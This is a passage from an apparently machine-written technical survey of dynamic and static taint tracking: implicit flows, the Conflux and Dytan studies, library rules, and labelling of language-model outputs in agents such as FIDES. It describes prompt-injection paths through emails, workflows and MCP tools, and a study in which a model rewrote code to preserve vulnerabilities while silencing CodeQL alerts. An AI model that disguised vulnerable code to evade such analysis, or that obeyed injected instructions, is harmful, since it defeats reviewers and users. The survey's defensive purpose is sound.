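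Explicit tracking found all the integrity problems and every problem in the 46 Node.js programs. The browser scripts needed observable tracking. Hidden flows appeared in only five programs and revealed no further security problems. Following branches in the Node.js code produced extra reports for five programs, and Staicu and colleagues judged all of those reports false positives.

This is good evidence for explicit tracking in server code with ordinary flaws, but the sample was only 46 programs and was not random. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.7%, using the Wilson interval.

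The evidence on hidden flows is weaker. To observe one, the tests have to take a branch in one run and skip it in another. Staicu and colleagues measured what share of the branches that depended on sensitive data had been tested both ways. It was 100% for 54% of the programs, but zero for five of the ten browser scripts and 2% for a sixth. Hidden flows seem most likely to matter in these scripts, because their authors may be trying to get information past a defence. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often hidden flows matter in hostile code.

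The browser scripts also show how a defence can lead attackers to leak information through branches. The browser stops a script from directly reading an image from another site, but the script can measure the image's width and branch on the result to find out whether someone is logged in there. Staicu and colleagues expect attackers to use more sophisticated flows, possibly hidden ones, as controls get stronger. A test on programs without such controls would not reveal this shift.

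### What following branches costs

Both upgrade rules interrupt a program when they raise an alarm, but no-sensitive-upgrade raised 5.46 times as many alarms as permissive-upgrade on average. This figure counts each place in the code once and leaves out programs where neither rule raised an alarm. Even with permissive-upgrade, most alarms did not correspond to any flow from a source to a sink.

Staicu and colleagues also measured label creep, the growth of labelled data during a run. Their measure is the share of all assignments to variables and fields that write labelled data:

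> label creep ratio = assignments of labelled values / all assignments

The ratio rose during most runs. Under permissive-upgrade, it peaked at about 20% on average. The paper calls this relatively low and attributes it to policies that each target one known problem. An agent that labels everything it reads from the web or a mailbox would probably start with a higher ratio.

Explicit tracking had a ratio 45.4% lower than observable tracking, which was only 0.3% lower than permissive-upgrade. So nearly all the extra labels come from branches that the program takes. The number of operations the tracker had to handle, a rough measure of running time, followed the same pattern. The browser scripts averaged 5,919 operations with explicit tracking, 19,555 with observable tracking and 20,890 with full tracking. The injection programs showed only a small increase.

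Extra labels produce extra alarms only when they reach a sink, and they have more chances to do so in a long-running program. One earlier debugging tool marked almost all of a program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure because it followed every branch.

### Narrowing the reach of a branch

That example comes from Hough and Bell's *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (2021). Their system, Conflux, extends a Java taint tracker. They tried to get the benefit of following branches with fewer useless labels by following only the branches that seem to determine a value closely.

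The usual approach applies a branch's label to everything the program writes until the possible paths meet again, which can be much later. Hough and Bell give the example of a function that turns plus signs into spaces and throws an exception if the input already contains a space. Because of the exception, the paths only meet at the end of the function, so once the function reads a plus sign, that sign's label spreads to every later character of the output.

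Conflux makes three changes:

- It ignores comparisons such as "greater than" and follows only tests of equality, including true-or-false tests. This idea is called strict control dependence, and comes from earlier work by Bao and colleagues.
- It applies the label only to instructions that cannot run unless the program took that side of the branch. In the plus-sign example, the label reaches the space that replaces the plus sign and goes no further. Hough and Bell call this smaller region the binding scope.
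- It ignores some branches in loops, using a rule that they call loop-relative stability.

The loop rule is easiest to see in code that decodes web addresses, where `%41` stands for the letter A:

```python
while i < len(text):
    if text[i] == "%":
        out[n] = from_hex(text[i+1:i+3])  # should get the label of "%"
        i += 3                            # should not
    else:
        out[n] = text[i]
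        i += 1
    n += 1
```

If the counter `i` gets the label of the first percent sign, every character the program later looks up with `i` can get that label too. Conflux compares what changes from one pass of the loop to the next. The test checks a different character each time, but `i += 3` always updates the same variable in the same way, so any other percent sign could have caused the update. Conflux therefore treats the connection between the percent sign and `i` as weak and drops the label. It keeps the label on the decoded character because each pass writes that character to a new position.

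This rule is sensible for decoding text but can fail for routing. When the published rules are applied by hand to a Java version of the email code, with the two addresses written as literals, the recipient gets a label if the program handles a single email, but not if the code runs inside a loop over the inbox. In the loop, the answer changes from email to email while each assignment always puts the same address in the same variable, and Conflux ignores that pattern.

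### Precision and recall for four policies

To measure accuracy, Hough and Bell made 48 tests from functions that encode or decode text, taken from the Java Class Library and seven other widely used Java projects. They chose these functions because encoding and decoding keep all the information in the input, so it is clear which input characters each output character represents. Each test gave every input character its own label and then compared the labels on the output with the correct ones.

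They compared Conflux with three other policies. Data-only ignores branches, basic-control follows all of them with the usual scope, and strict control dependence follows equality tests with the usual scope. Adding up their counts over all 48 tests, which contain 1,404 correct labels, gives these results:

| Policy | Correct labels found | Wrong labels added | Precision | Recall | Tests with the best or joint best F1 score |
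| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-only | 754 | 0 | 100% | 53.7% | 23 |
| Basic-control | 1,404 | 9,436 | 13.0% | 100% | 3 |
| Strict control dependence | 1,272 | 2,339 | 35.2% | 90.6% | 21 |
| Conflux | 1,164 | 96 | 92.4% | 82.9% | 43 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and is high only if both are high:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Conflux had the best score on 43 of the 48 tests, including 25 ties. On many encoding tests it found no more than data-only tracking did, because the code checked whether a character fell within a range, and Conflux does not follow range checks. All 96 of its wrong labels came from two tests of the same decoder in the Java Class Library.

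The two perfect figures in the table result from the study's design. To isolate the effect of branches, Hough and Bell included only functions on which data-only would add no wrong labels and basic-control would miss none. That was reasonable, but it means we shouldn't expect 100% precision from explicit tracking elsewhere.

Basic-control's 13% precision also depends on the length of the input. Each test used eight units of text, such as eight characters to encode. If every output gets all eight labels when it should have one, precision is 1/8, or 12.5%. With 1,024 units it would be about 0.1%. When Hough and Bell ran inputs of up to 1,024 units, the F1 score fell towards zero in 45 of the 48 tests for basic-control and in 22 for strict control dependence. Conflux's score stayed constant in all but two, which is perhaps a stronger result than its lead on short inputs.

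Hough and Bell also tried the policies on five reported failures in open-source Java projects, to see which input characters each policy would mark as relevant to the crash. Data-only marked a single character across all five failures, while basic-control marked almost everything. Conflux and strict control dependence were more useful, and Conflux usually marked less, but neither isolated the cause cleanly. Hough and Bell had no agreed correct answer to score against, so how useful these results are is a matter of judgement.

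neu-se's *Conflux*, the public code repository for the project, includes the benchmark and all four policies, so a team can rerun the comparison. It needs Java 8, however, and Hough and Bell say that programs designed to evade analysis are outside its scope.

### Leaks in security code

Text conversion is a narrow test, and nobody attacks a text encoder to learn which branch it took. In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues studied code where branches matter more, using three methods of logging in to a Java SSH server and three cryptographic functions. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret, ran a static analysis that enforces non-interference, and checked by hand whether each reported leak could really happen.

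The analysis raised 887 alarms, of which 870 were about implicit flows, and 725 of those (83%) were false. Most of the false alarms came from unchecked exceptions, which almost any line of Java can in principle throw, for instance by using an object that does not exist. A crash at a particular point could reveal which branch the program was in, so the analysis reported 757 possible leaks through these exceptions, but 706 of them could never happen.

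The same study also contains a strong argument for following branches, though people often cite this result as an argument against it. Of the 162 real leaks that King and colleagues confirmed, 145 were implicit. In the SSH login code, all 67 real leaks were implicit, so a tool that tracks only explicit flows would have reported nothing there.

Their counts also show what happens if a developer reads some kinds of alarm and ignores others:

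| Alarms the developer reads | Alarms | Real leaks | Precision | Share of the 162 real leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit flows | 17 | 17 | 100% | 10% |
| Explicit flows and ordinary branches | 63 | 49 | 78% | 30% |
| Everything except unchecked exceptions | 130 | 111 | 85% | 69% |
| Everything | 887 | 162 | 18% | 100% |

Skipping the unchecked exceptions would have removed 97% of the false alarms and kept more than two-thirds of the real leaks. The results in the third row may be slightly too favorable, because King and colleagues did not count deliberately thrown exceptions as false alarms. But ordinary branches alone had a false-alarm rate of only 30%, which many security teams would accept.

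"Real" here means only that the leak violates non-interference. Some leaks were trivial, such as ciphertext whose length depends on the length of the message. Others revealed whether a username was valid, but only after the user had entered the right password. King and colleagues did not judge how severe the leaks were, so their figure of 145 implicit leaks is not a count of vulnerabilities.

A dynamic tracker would avoid most of these false alarms because it registers only exceptions that occur. But it would miss hidden flows, in which an observer learns something from an exception not occurring. Developers who use the static approach also end up writing extra exception handlers. Civitas, a voting system written in a language that enforces non-interference, had 568 empty catch blocks in about 13,000 lines of code. The programmers had named the exception `imposs`, presumably for "impossible",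 in 429 of them.

### How much of memory loses its label

Another way to judge the effect of branches is to count how much data goes unlabelled when a tracker ignores them. *Dytan* (Clause, Li and Orso, 2007) did this for the Firefox browser and the compression program gzip. It labelled everything that Firefox read from the network and the file that gzip compressed, then counted the labelled bytes in memory at the end. Ignoring branches reduced the count by 20% to almost 45%.

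Clause and colleagues compared each policy with their most cautious one, which follows all branches and adds some labels for branches that the program skipped. The Conflux benchmark showed that a policy like that can add far more wrong labels than right ones, so these figures are not miss rates. The test also had no sinks, so it is unclear whether any of the lost labels would have mattered. The result does show that branches influence a large amount of data even in ordinary programs.

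Programs often use a value to work out where in memory to look, as when they read an entry from a table. In the same experiment, ignoring these lookups mattered at least as much as ignoring branches. When Clause and colleagues ignored both, the total loss rose to between about 40% and more than 60%. A tracker's handling of lookups is therefore worth checking before its handling of branches. Following branches also took more time. Dytan's overhead on gzip was about 30 times the normal running time for data flows alone, and about 50 times with branches.

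### Whether good faith is enough

Staicu and colleagues attribute their results to the intentions of the people who wrote the code. The flaws in the Node.js programs were mistakes, whereas the browser scripts may have been malicious. This suggests a general argument for ignoring branches in code written in good faith. An honest developer has no reason to disguise a flow, so data will normally move by copying. An outsider controls the data but not the code, so at a branch they can only choose among values that the developer wrote. A two-way branch also reveals at most one bit. Following every branch would then take a lot of work and find few additional flows.

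Ordinary code does not always copy its input into its output. In 15 of the 48 tests by Hough and Bell, data-only tracking lost every correct label, and this was ordinary library code. One function that converts text for web pages checks each special character and picks a constant string to replace it, so the replacement contains nothing copied from the input. Parsers do similar things. Hough and Bell found that the JavaScript engine Rhino turned the word `finally` into a token by branching on its second letter, the only letter that influenced the result.

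How much this matters depends on how finely a tracker labels text. The tests used only characters that needed converting. Normal text also contains letters that the function copies, so a tracker with one label per string would usually keep the label. A tracker with one label per character could still lose the labels that matter most. For example, a function that converts `&lt;` back to `<` may copy the surrounding letters but create the bracket from a constant. The bracket would then have no label, even though an attacker needs it to insert a tag into a web page. Developers can fix this without tracking every branch by writing a propagation rule for the decoder that labels its whole output whenever its input has a label.

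The claim about developer-chosen values holds only for some sinks. If the danger is that an outsider's text runs as a command, choosing between two harmless commands gives the outsider very little. The 19 Node.js programs with injection flaws had this kind of problem, which helps explain why explicit tracking did so well on them. If the sink grants access, approves an applicant or pays an invoice, the choice alone can do all the damage, even though the developer wrote both "approve" and "reject" as constants. King and colleagues found real leaks in login code for much the same reason, since that code exists to turn a secret into a yes or a no.

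The limit of one bit also offers less protection than it seems to. King and colleagues describe a function that compares a secret number with one supplied by the caller and prints which is larger. A caller could find a 32-bit secret in about 32 calls by halving the range each time. In the email program, an outsider who writes all the emails gets 40 choices in a single batch. One bit may be enough for an outsider who wants to influence a decision rather than learn a secret.

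The assumption that outsiders don't control the code is reasonable for software that people write and review. It was false for the browser scripts, and it should be reconsidered when a model writes the code after reading untrusted text.

For orchestration code written by people, whether to track branches should depend on the sink. Explicit tracking is a good default where the danger is in the content, such as a shell command, a file path or a database query. Following branches everywhere would add many labels and, judging by the Node.js programs, mostly false alarms. Where the danger is in which action the code takes, explicit tracking gives little protection, and somebody has to deal with the branches that lead to that sink, which should be few enough to review by hand.

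One easy option is to replace such a branch with a lookup, like the one shown earlier for the email program, where `urgent` is the key and the address is the value. If the tracker has a rule that passes a label from the key to the value found, `recipient` gets a label whether the answer is yes or no. All four policies that Hough and Bell tested have such a rule for array indexes, including the one that ignores branches. The tracker would then block every message until the developer endorsed the choice of address, which puts the decision in one visible place. However, a later edit could turn the lookup back into an `if` statement. The program would behave as before, but an explicit tracker would stop labeling the recipient without any warning.

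## Writing rules for libraries, storage and model calls

Replacing a branch with a lookup only helps if the tracker has a rule for lookups. Most of what orchestration code does also needs rules, including calling libraries, saving data and sending text to models. Where a rule is missing, the tracker usually loses the label and gives no warning.

### Operations a tracker cannot see into

Zhang and colleagues divide operations into transparent and opaque. A function written in JavaScript is transparent to Shar. Shar observes every operation inside it, so it needs no rule for the function as a whole. An opaque operation hides at least part of its data flow, usually because it belongs to the compiled engine. Shar has fixed behaviour for the most basic opaque operations, such as arithmetic, but needs a rule for each of the others.

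In the React Router flaw, a single line of application code, which loads the visitor's session, sets off seven native operations, including a Base64 decoder and a JSON parser. If the tracker had no rule for the decoder, the decoded text would have no label. Later rules would work correctly but have no label to pass on, so the program would open the attacker's file without an alert.

If a tracker had correct rules for 95% of operations and the gaps fell at random, a label would survive seven operations about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). In practice, people write rules for common operations first, so the odds are probably better in ordinary code and worse in code that uses unusual libraries.

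CodeQL, the static analysis tool behind GitHub's code scanning, doesn't pass labels through a library call unless it has a rule for that call. A tracker could instead label the output of any unknown operation that receives labelled input, which would cause fewer misses but more false alarms.

Even an operation with a rule can lose labels. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) tested CodeQL on 172 flows it had correctly reported in real JavaScript packages. They showed a language model each alert and asked it to rewrite one function along the flow, keeping the vulnerability and making the change look like routine maintenance. With three attempts per flow, the model made the alert disappear in 26.2% of cases.

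In 64 of the 70 rewrites that silenced an alert, CodeQL lost the label inside a library function it already had a rule for. One of these rewrites took a shell command built with plus signs and instead put the pieces in an array and joined them with ` | `. CodeQL's command-injection rule recognised `join` only when the separator was a single space. Another 43 rewrites used the standard URL constructor, and CodeQL's rule for it passed the label to the URL's query but not to its path.

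The 26.2% shows that anyone who edits code in response to an alert can easily hit the gaps. It is not a miss rate for ordinary code, since the same model silenced no alerts when it refactored the same functions without seeing them. A second tool gives only limited help. ODGen, a separately built analyzer, also missed 74% of the silencing rewrites it was able to analyze.

### Rules for strings, callbacks and files

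Mystra rules are short. These three are lightly simplified from the paper:

```
# Joining strings
rule concat(...parts):
    propagate @self, parts -> @ret

# Running a function on every element of an array
rule map(callback):
    inject  @self[*]     -> callback.param[0]
    extract callback.ret -> @ret[*]

# Writing a file and reading it back
let saved[string] -> taint
rule writeFile(path, data):
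    set saved[path.value] = data.taint
rule readFile(path):
    propagate saved[path.value] -> @ret
```

Here `@self` is the object the program calls the operation on, `@ret` is the result, and `[*]` stands for any element. The first rule is the string-joining rule described earlier.

`map` is harder because it is partly opaque. In `emails.map(e => e.subject)`, which returns a list of subject lines, the engine's loop is hidden, but the developer's function, `e => e.subject`, is visible each time it runs. The `inject` line puts the label of the array's elements on the function's first argument, and Shar then follows the label through the function as usual. The `extract` line collects the labels of everything the function returns and puts them on the new array.

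Since `[*]` covers all elements, one email from a stranger labels every subject line in the result, including those from colleagues. This error is safe, but it contributes to label creep.

The file rules preserve labels when data is saved to disk, since labels are attached to values in memory and a file stores only the bytes. The `let` line creates a table of labels indexed by file path. Writing a file stores the data's label under its path, and reading from the same path restores it. As written, the rules compare paths as text, so a label would be lost if the program renamed the file or spelled the path differently when reading it.

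Sometimes the path is not available. In Python, a program opens a file first and then calls `f.write` with only the text. Shar only partly detected the Astrbot attack because the rule for `f.write` could not identify the file being written to.

### How well models write the rules

*WhyFlow* (2025) describes writing CodeQL rules by hand as time-consuming and error-prone. It notes that incomplete rules remain a practical problem because libraries change often and rarely document how their outputs depend on their inputs.

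Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could write the rules. They asked it to cover 32 patterns of behaviour in 56 functions, which handle binary data, compression, URL parameters and arrays. All 32 rules compiled at the first attempt, but only 19 worked when the program ran. Most of the failures occurred because the model had attached the rule to the wrong operation, so the rule never took effect. The model then received one round of feedback, which gave the name and number of arguments of the operation the engine had performed, but not the correct rule. After that, 29 rules worked. The three remaining failures involved callbacks on arrays.

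With 32 cases, the Wilson interval for the final rate is 76% to 97%. The model also wrote its own tests, so a misunderstanding about a function could appear in both the rule and the test. Still, the increase from 19 to 29 suggests that anyone who uses a model to write rules should run them, because a successful compile is weak evidence that a rule is correct.

In a separate comparison, model-written rules for the Node.js standard library covered 135 of the 139 functions that CodeQL covers, in 63 lines instead of 1,149. A function counts as covered if a rule exists for it. The 135 of 139 figure is not a recall rate, because labels often disappeared inside functions that CodeQL already covered.

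### Form data in n8n

The most instructive failure in the evaluation of Shar involves a flaw in n8n, because the tracker labelled both too little and too much in the same run. OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains the flaw. An n8n user can build a form with several pages, where a field on a later page repeats something the visitor typed earlier, for example by showing "Thank you" followed by their name. If that field's text began with an equals sign, n8n evaluated it twice. The first pass inserted the visitor's name, and the second ran the result as an expression. A visitor who hadn't logged in could therefore enter an expression instead of a name, and n8n would evaluate it.

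n8n's maintainers thought this unlikely to happen in practice. A form designer has no reason to add the equals sign, and running commands on the server would have required a second flaw to escape the restrictions on expressions. They rated the severity as high rather than critical and fixed the flaw in February 2026.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the form data as it arrived in n8n, which has 8,772 files, and ran the attack. The label stayed on the data from the web request to three database writes, along paths with up to 278 recorded nodes. The program then read the text back from the database without its label. Shar raised no alert when the program passed that text to `new Function()`, which turns text into runnable code.

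A rule like the one for files would not have been enough for databases. A program finds a file by its path, but it finds a database value with a query, which may name a table, filter the rows and pick some columns. To restore the right label, the tracker would have to analyze the SQL to work out which stored values a query returns.

Three of the run's five alerts were for the database writes, as Zhang and colleagues expected. But forms normally store what people type, so harmless visitors would presumably trigger the same alerts. The other two alerts were false and came from TypeORM, a library n8n uses to convert objects into database rows. When TypeORM merged objects, the label spread from the form's fields to internal metadata, some of which the program later used to check whether files existed.

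The false alarm and the miss need separate fixes. According to Zhang and colleagues, labelling each form field separately, rather than the whole submission, would remove this kind of false alarm. The simplest fix for the miss would be to treat everything read from the database as untrusted, much as CodeQL treats every file read as a source. That would have caught the attack, but it would also label as untrusted every record the company's own staff had written. Storing each value's label alongside it in the database would be more precise, but requires changing the application.

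### Carrying labels between workflow steps

Automated workflows have a similar problem whenever one step passes data to the next. On GitHub Actions, for example, a comment on a project can start a workflow in which a shell script reads the comment, a JavaScript program processes it and another program sends it to a model. Each step may run in its own process, and labels stored in a process's memory disappear when that process ends.

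Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, built a tool called JAW to find workflows whose AI agent an outsider could take over. Its tracking component carries labels across steps like this:

1. JAW puts a unique token in each field that an outsider controls, such as the text of a comment. When a program reads a value containing the token, JAW labels it.
2. Inside a JavaScript or Python program, JAW records where each labelled string came from and which of its characters have the label. Cutting the string shortens the labelled range, and joining it to another string shifts the range.
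3. When a step writes the string to an output, JAW saves the label in a separate record. It wraps the string in a temporary marker that contains the record's identifier.
4. When the next step reads the string, JAW removes the marker before the program's own code receives the value. It then looks up the record and restores the label.

Mystra's file rule finds a label by where the data is stored, whereas JAW's marker travels with the data. The marker usually survives because the expressions that connect steps on GitHub can format, join and convert values, but have no general way to cut or replace part of a string. On a platform whose expressions can do that, they could damage the marker. The marker's extra characters could also cause an exact comparison between steps to fail, such as a check that a value equals "approved".

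JAW treats the request to the model as the final sink, so its result shows which parts of a prompt came from an outsider and what happened to them before they reached the model. Fendley and colleagues do not measure how often taint labels are lost before that point, so there is no miss rate to compare with Shar's.

JAW runs each workflow in a test environment, where nobody is trying to fool the tracker. A team using the same idea in production would have to make the identifiers hard to guess and remove any markers from incoming text. Otherwise an outsider might be able to forge a marker and give hostile text a harmless label.

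### A rule for the model call

A call to a language model is another opaque operation, and it is hard to write a rule for one because the model may copy its input, rephrase it, reduce it to a number or ignore it. Some agent systems assign a label to each output while the agent runs, but a static tool has to determine the label from the code.

*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied what real programs do with these calls, starting with Python files from GitHub that insert values into prompts. GPT-5.2 found each call, generated a realistic value for each slot in the prompt, and answered the completed prompts. The first version of the study produced 9,083 input-output pairs from 4,154 files.

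They sorted the pairs into 24 categories, based on how much of the input remains in the output and what form the output takes. There are five levels of preservation:

| What remains of the input | Example | Most common category at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact words | "GDP of France" reappears in the answer | Keywords repeated (41.2% of pairs) |
| The meaning, in new words | "fix the login bug" becomes a sentence about an authentication issue | Paraphrase (14.4%) |
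| A compressed version | A 500-word document becomes two sentences | General summary (5.0%) |
| A single signal | A product review becomes the score 4 | Computed number (5.8%) |
| Nothing visible | A general system prompt leaves no trace | Ignored (13.2%) |

A pair can belong to several categories. The second most common category, at 38.2%, spans several levels because the model writes something new as the input directs. The urgency check in the email program is a single signal because it reduces the whole email to a yes or no.

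The output can be prose, structured data such as JSON, or something a computer can execute. A request is usually harmless when the model rephrases it in prose, but it could be an injection when the model turns it into a database query. The same input can fall into different categories depending on the surrounding prompt, so Xu and colleagues assign categories separately for each call.

Two of the researchers independently categorised 200 pairs. Their agreement was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement between their final answers and the model's, which covered the full set, was 0.82.

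To test the effect on taint analysis, they used 353 pairs, each made up of a prompt input and a dangerous operation in the same file. Reviewers decided that an attacker who controlled the input could influence the operation in 110 of these. The first version of the study reported these results:

| Method | Real flows found (of 110) | False alarms (of 243) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
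| Pass the label through every model call and report every pair | 110 | 243 | 31.2% | 100% |
| Same, but drop the label if the categories say the model did not use the input | 108 | 204 | 34.6% | 98.2% |
| A model reads the code, prompt and output | 88 | 28 | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| Same, with the categories added to its prompt | 78 | 9 | 89.7% | 70.9% |
| Drop labels by category, then have a model check the code alone | 96 | 2 | 98.0% | 87.3% |

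The last method had an F1 score of 92.3% in an earlier version of the study. In the current version, which has 25 categories and 8,119 pairs, it scores 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for a model that reads the code without the categories and 47.5% for reporting everything. The current figures are the ones to use. The drop of more than ten points between versions also suggests that the result depends a good deal on the details of the set-up.

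In the first version, the categories alone removed only 39 of the 243 false alarms. The second stage removed most of the rest by having a model check whether the output could reach the dangerous operation. This check involves following ordinary code after the call, and a conventional tracker can do much of it.

Dropping labels because an input seemed not to affect the model's output is also risky. The categories come from one output for one plausible, harmless value, whereas an attacker chooses a value that is more likely to affect the output. In 2 of the 41 pairs where every category indicated no effect, the reviewers decided that an attacker could still reach the operation (an interval of 1% to 16% for the rate). That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which warnings to read first, but for a tracker that blocks operations, passing the label through every model call is a better default.

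Xu and colleagues also tried the method on six real prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, before and after each fix, and got all 12 cases right. But they appear to have assigned the categories after seeing how the model responded to the attack. A developer cannot do this when trying to prevent an unknown attack.

### From model output to dangerous operations

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the second half of the path with a static tracker for Python that treats the model's output as the source. The tracker has a built-in list of 97 functions that call models, and 236 sinks that run code, access files, query databases or send data over a network. Developers often wrap model calls in their own functions, so the tracker uses a language model to find these wrappers from the surrounding code and adds them to the list.

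The tracker then searches forward from the sources and backward from the sinks, and keeps the paths where the two searches meet. Finally, a language model discards paths where the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can influence, or where a check along the way makes the output safe.

He and colleagues tried TaintP2X on 35 known vulnerabilities and found 27 (77.1%, with an interval of 61% to 88%). They also ran it on 4,772 popular open-source projects and measured what each part contributed:

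| Parts in use | Real flows | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static tracking with the built-in list | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Adding the search for wrappers | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| Adding the model's review of each path | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Adding the check for fixed prompts (full system) | 78 | 36 | 68% |

A developer using the full system would spend about a third of their time on false alarms instead of two-thirds, but would miss some real flows. The researchers count four such misses, but the number of real flows reported fell from 95 to 78, which implies 17. They also report 101 paths in 75 projects overall, while the last row of their results table adds up to 114 reports. The paper does not reconcile these figures, so the precision is best taken as roughly two-thirds. Developers had confirmed seven of the 40 issues the researchers submitted and fixed five of those.

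Some false alarms came from functions that the tool mistook for model calls, or from commands that the program ran safely. The tool can also miss flows when a program loads modules or creates code while running, which is common in this kind of software.

One of their case studies shows why rules that remove labels need particular care. The coding tool gpt-engineer lets a model choose which files to edit. To keep the edits inside one folder, it checks that each path starts with `/tmp/repo/`. A path such as `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` passes this check because the program does not resolve the `..` parts first. A tracker whose rule removes the label after the check would have approved the write.

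### Boundaries to check in orchestration code

Developers should check each place where data leaves the running program. An easy test is to send one labelled and one unlabelled string across each boundary and see whether the first arrives with the same label and the second with none. If keeping exact labels is impractical, the safe choice is to label everything that comes back.

- **Serialisation.** Turning an object into text and back needs a rule in both directions. Shar has one for JSON, but in Chromium it lost the label when a page used `postMessage`, the browser's way of passing data between windows, because that route bypassed the code Shar was observing. If the tracker keeps one label per string, every field will come back labelled, even if only one was untrusted.
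- **Queues.** The program that takes a message off a queue may start long after the sender has finished. The label has to travel in the message itself, for instance in a header, and the receiver has to restore it before using the content.
- **Subprocesses.** Data can enter another program through its arguments, environment variables, standard input or temporary files. Unless the tracker also runs inside that program, its output should get the labels of everything that went in.
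- **Databases.** Each stored value needs its label saved next to it, or every read has to count as a source. Background jobs, imports and other services that write to the same tables need the same treatment, since a record that arrives without a label looks trusted.
- **Vector stores.** These databases save passages of text and retrieve the ones closest in meaning to a query, and agents often use them as memory. *MemLineage* (2026) treats the memory, the retrieval step and the agent's tools as the places where a record of origin matters, and has whoever writes an entry sign it. The tool that Cai and colleagues built saves an entry's history when it goes into storage and restores it on retrieval. Splitting a document into passages must copy the label to each one. An untrusted query can also influence which trusted passages the agent reads, and a label on the passages alone will not show that.
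- **Remote tools.** A tracker cannot follow data into a program on someone else's server, so the call itself has to be the sink and the result has to be a source. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) deals with servers that pass untrusted input to sensitive operations, and uses the descriptions that models read before calling a tool as an extra defence. A description may make a dangerous call less likely, but only a check in the orchestration code can refuse it.

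## Labelling what a language model returns

Passing a label through a model call is simple when the call has one input. In an agent, the orchestration code sends the model the whole conversation every time, so each answer has many inputs with different labels. The conservative rule gives the answer the combined labels of all of them. For a context with n items, labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ:

> ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

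The join operator, ⊔, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. The output is therefore untrusted if any input is untrusted, and secret if any input is secret.

A model's answer depends only on its context, its fixed weights and chance. If the answer carries the combined label of everything in the context, the label therefore cannot miss a flow inside the model, whether the model copied a sentence from an email or was only influenced by it. Few rules for ordinary code are that safe. However, this rule causes many false alarms, because it also labels answers that the untrusted text did not affect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through models as an open problem, and the combined label as all that one can currently assume.

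### One untrusted email

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest email from a supplier, put the delivery date in the calendar, and send the quarterly report to a colleague named Dana. The policy blocks any consequential call, such as sending a message or changing a calendar, unless the model produced it from trusted data alone.

| Step | What the conversation gains | Label of this item | Label of the whole conversation |
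| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The developer's instructions and the user's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The model's request to read the email, which the program carries out | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The text of the email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model's request to create a calendar entry, which the program refuses | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The model's request to send Dana the report, which the program refuses | Untrusted | Untrusted |

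The refusal in step 4 is correct under the policy, since the date came from the email. The refusal in step 5 is a false alarm if the model was only doing what the user asked. The program can't determine whether it was, because the request would have looked much the same if the email had told the agent to attach the payroll file too.

The program also refuses every later call in this conversation, because joining more labels can never make the result less restrictive. The order of the work therefore matters. If the model had sent the report before it opened the email, the program would have allowed it.

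Agents that use a command line have the same problem. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell for agents that keeps one label for each command and everything it starts. If a command opens a secret file without reading it, the shell still labels the output secret.

### How FIDES keeps the conversation trusted

In May 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented FIDES, an agent that follows the conservative rule but is designed to keep untrusted text out of the conversation.

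Each label in FIDES marks data as trusted or untrusted and gives the set of people who may read it. Combining two reader sets keeps only the people in both. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. Labels with this structure, in which any two have a join, form a lattice.

The program then runs the agent loop as follows:

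1. When a tool returns a result, code wrapped around the tool labels each field, such as the sender and the body of an email.
2. The program compares each field's label with the label of the conversation. If the field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the program stores the content in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails-result-0.body#`.
3. The model answers, and its answer gets the label of the conversation. It may use the variable's name as an argument in a tool call.
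4. The program replaces the name with the stored content and that content's own label. A call can therefore be trusted while one of its arguments is not.
5. The program checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the tool runs, and its result gets the combined labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if it comes from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. An injection can still trigger a message under the second policy, but the policy limits who can learn what from the message.

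In the example, the supplier's email goes into a variable, so the conversation stays trusted and the program lets the agent send Dana the report. For the calendar entry, the agent's model can have an isolated model extract the date from the variable. The date goes into a new variable labelled untrusted, which the agent's model can pass to the calendar tool without seeing the date. The program can then accept or reject the untrusted date by checking that one argument.

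This doesn't work if the next step depends on what the email says. If the user asks for a meeting only if the supplier wants one, the model has to learn something from the email. FIDES can have the isolated model answer in a fixed format, such as true or false, or one item from a list. The label records this format, with formats ordered by how much they can carry:

> true or false ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

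The model then opens the variable and reads the answer. A policy can accept an untrusted true or false in a trusted conversation while still rejecting untrusted free text, because a single bit cannot contain an instruction. Accepting the bit is an endorsement, and it gives outsiders a small influence over what the agent does.

### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy, but this guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from the sequence of tool calls. With ten harmless tools, each standing for a digit, four calls would be enough to reveal a four-digit code.

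The proof also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and treats the model as deterministic. It assumes that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are right. For example, FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but somebody may have shared the email more widely since.

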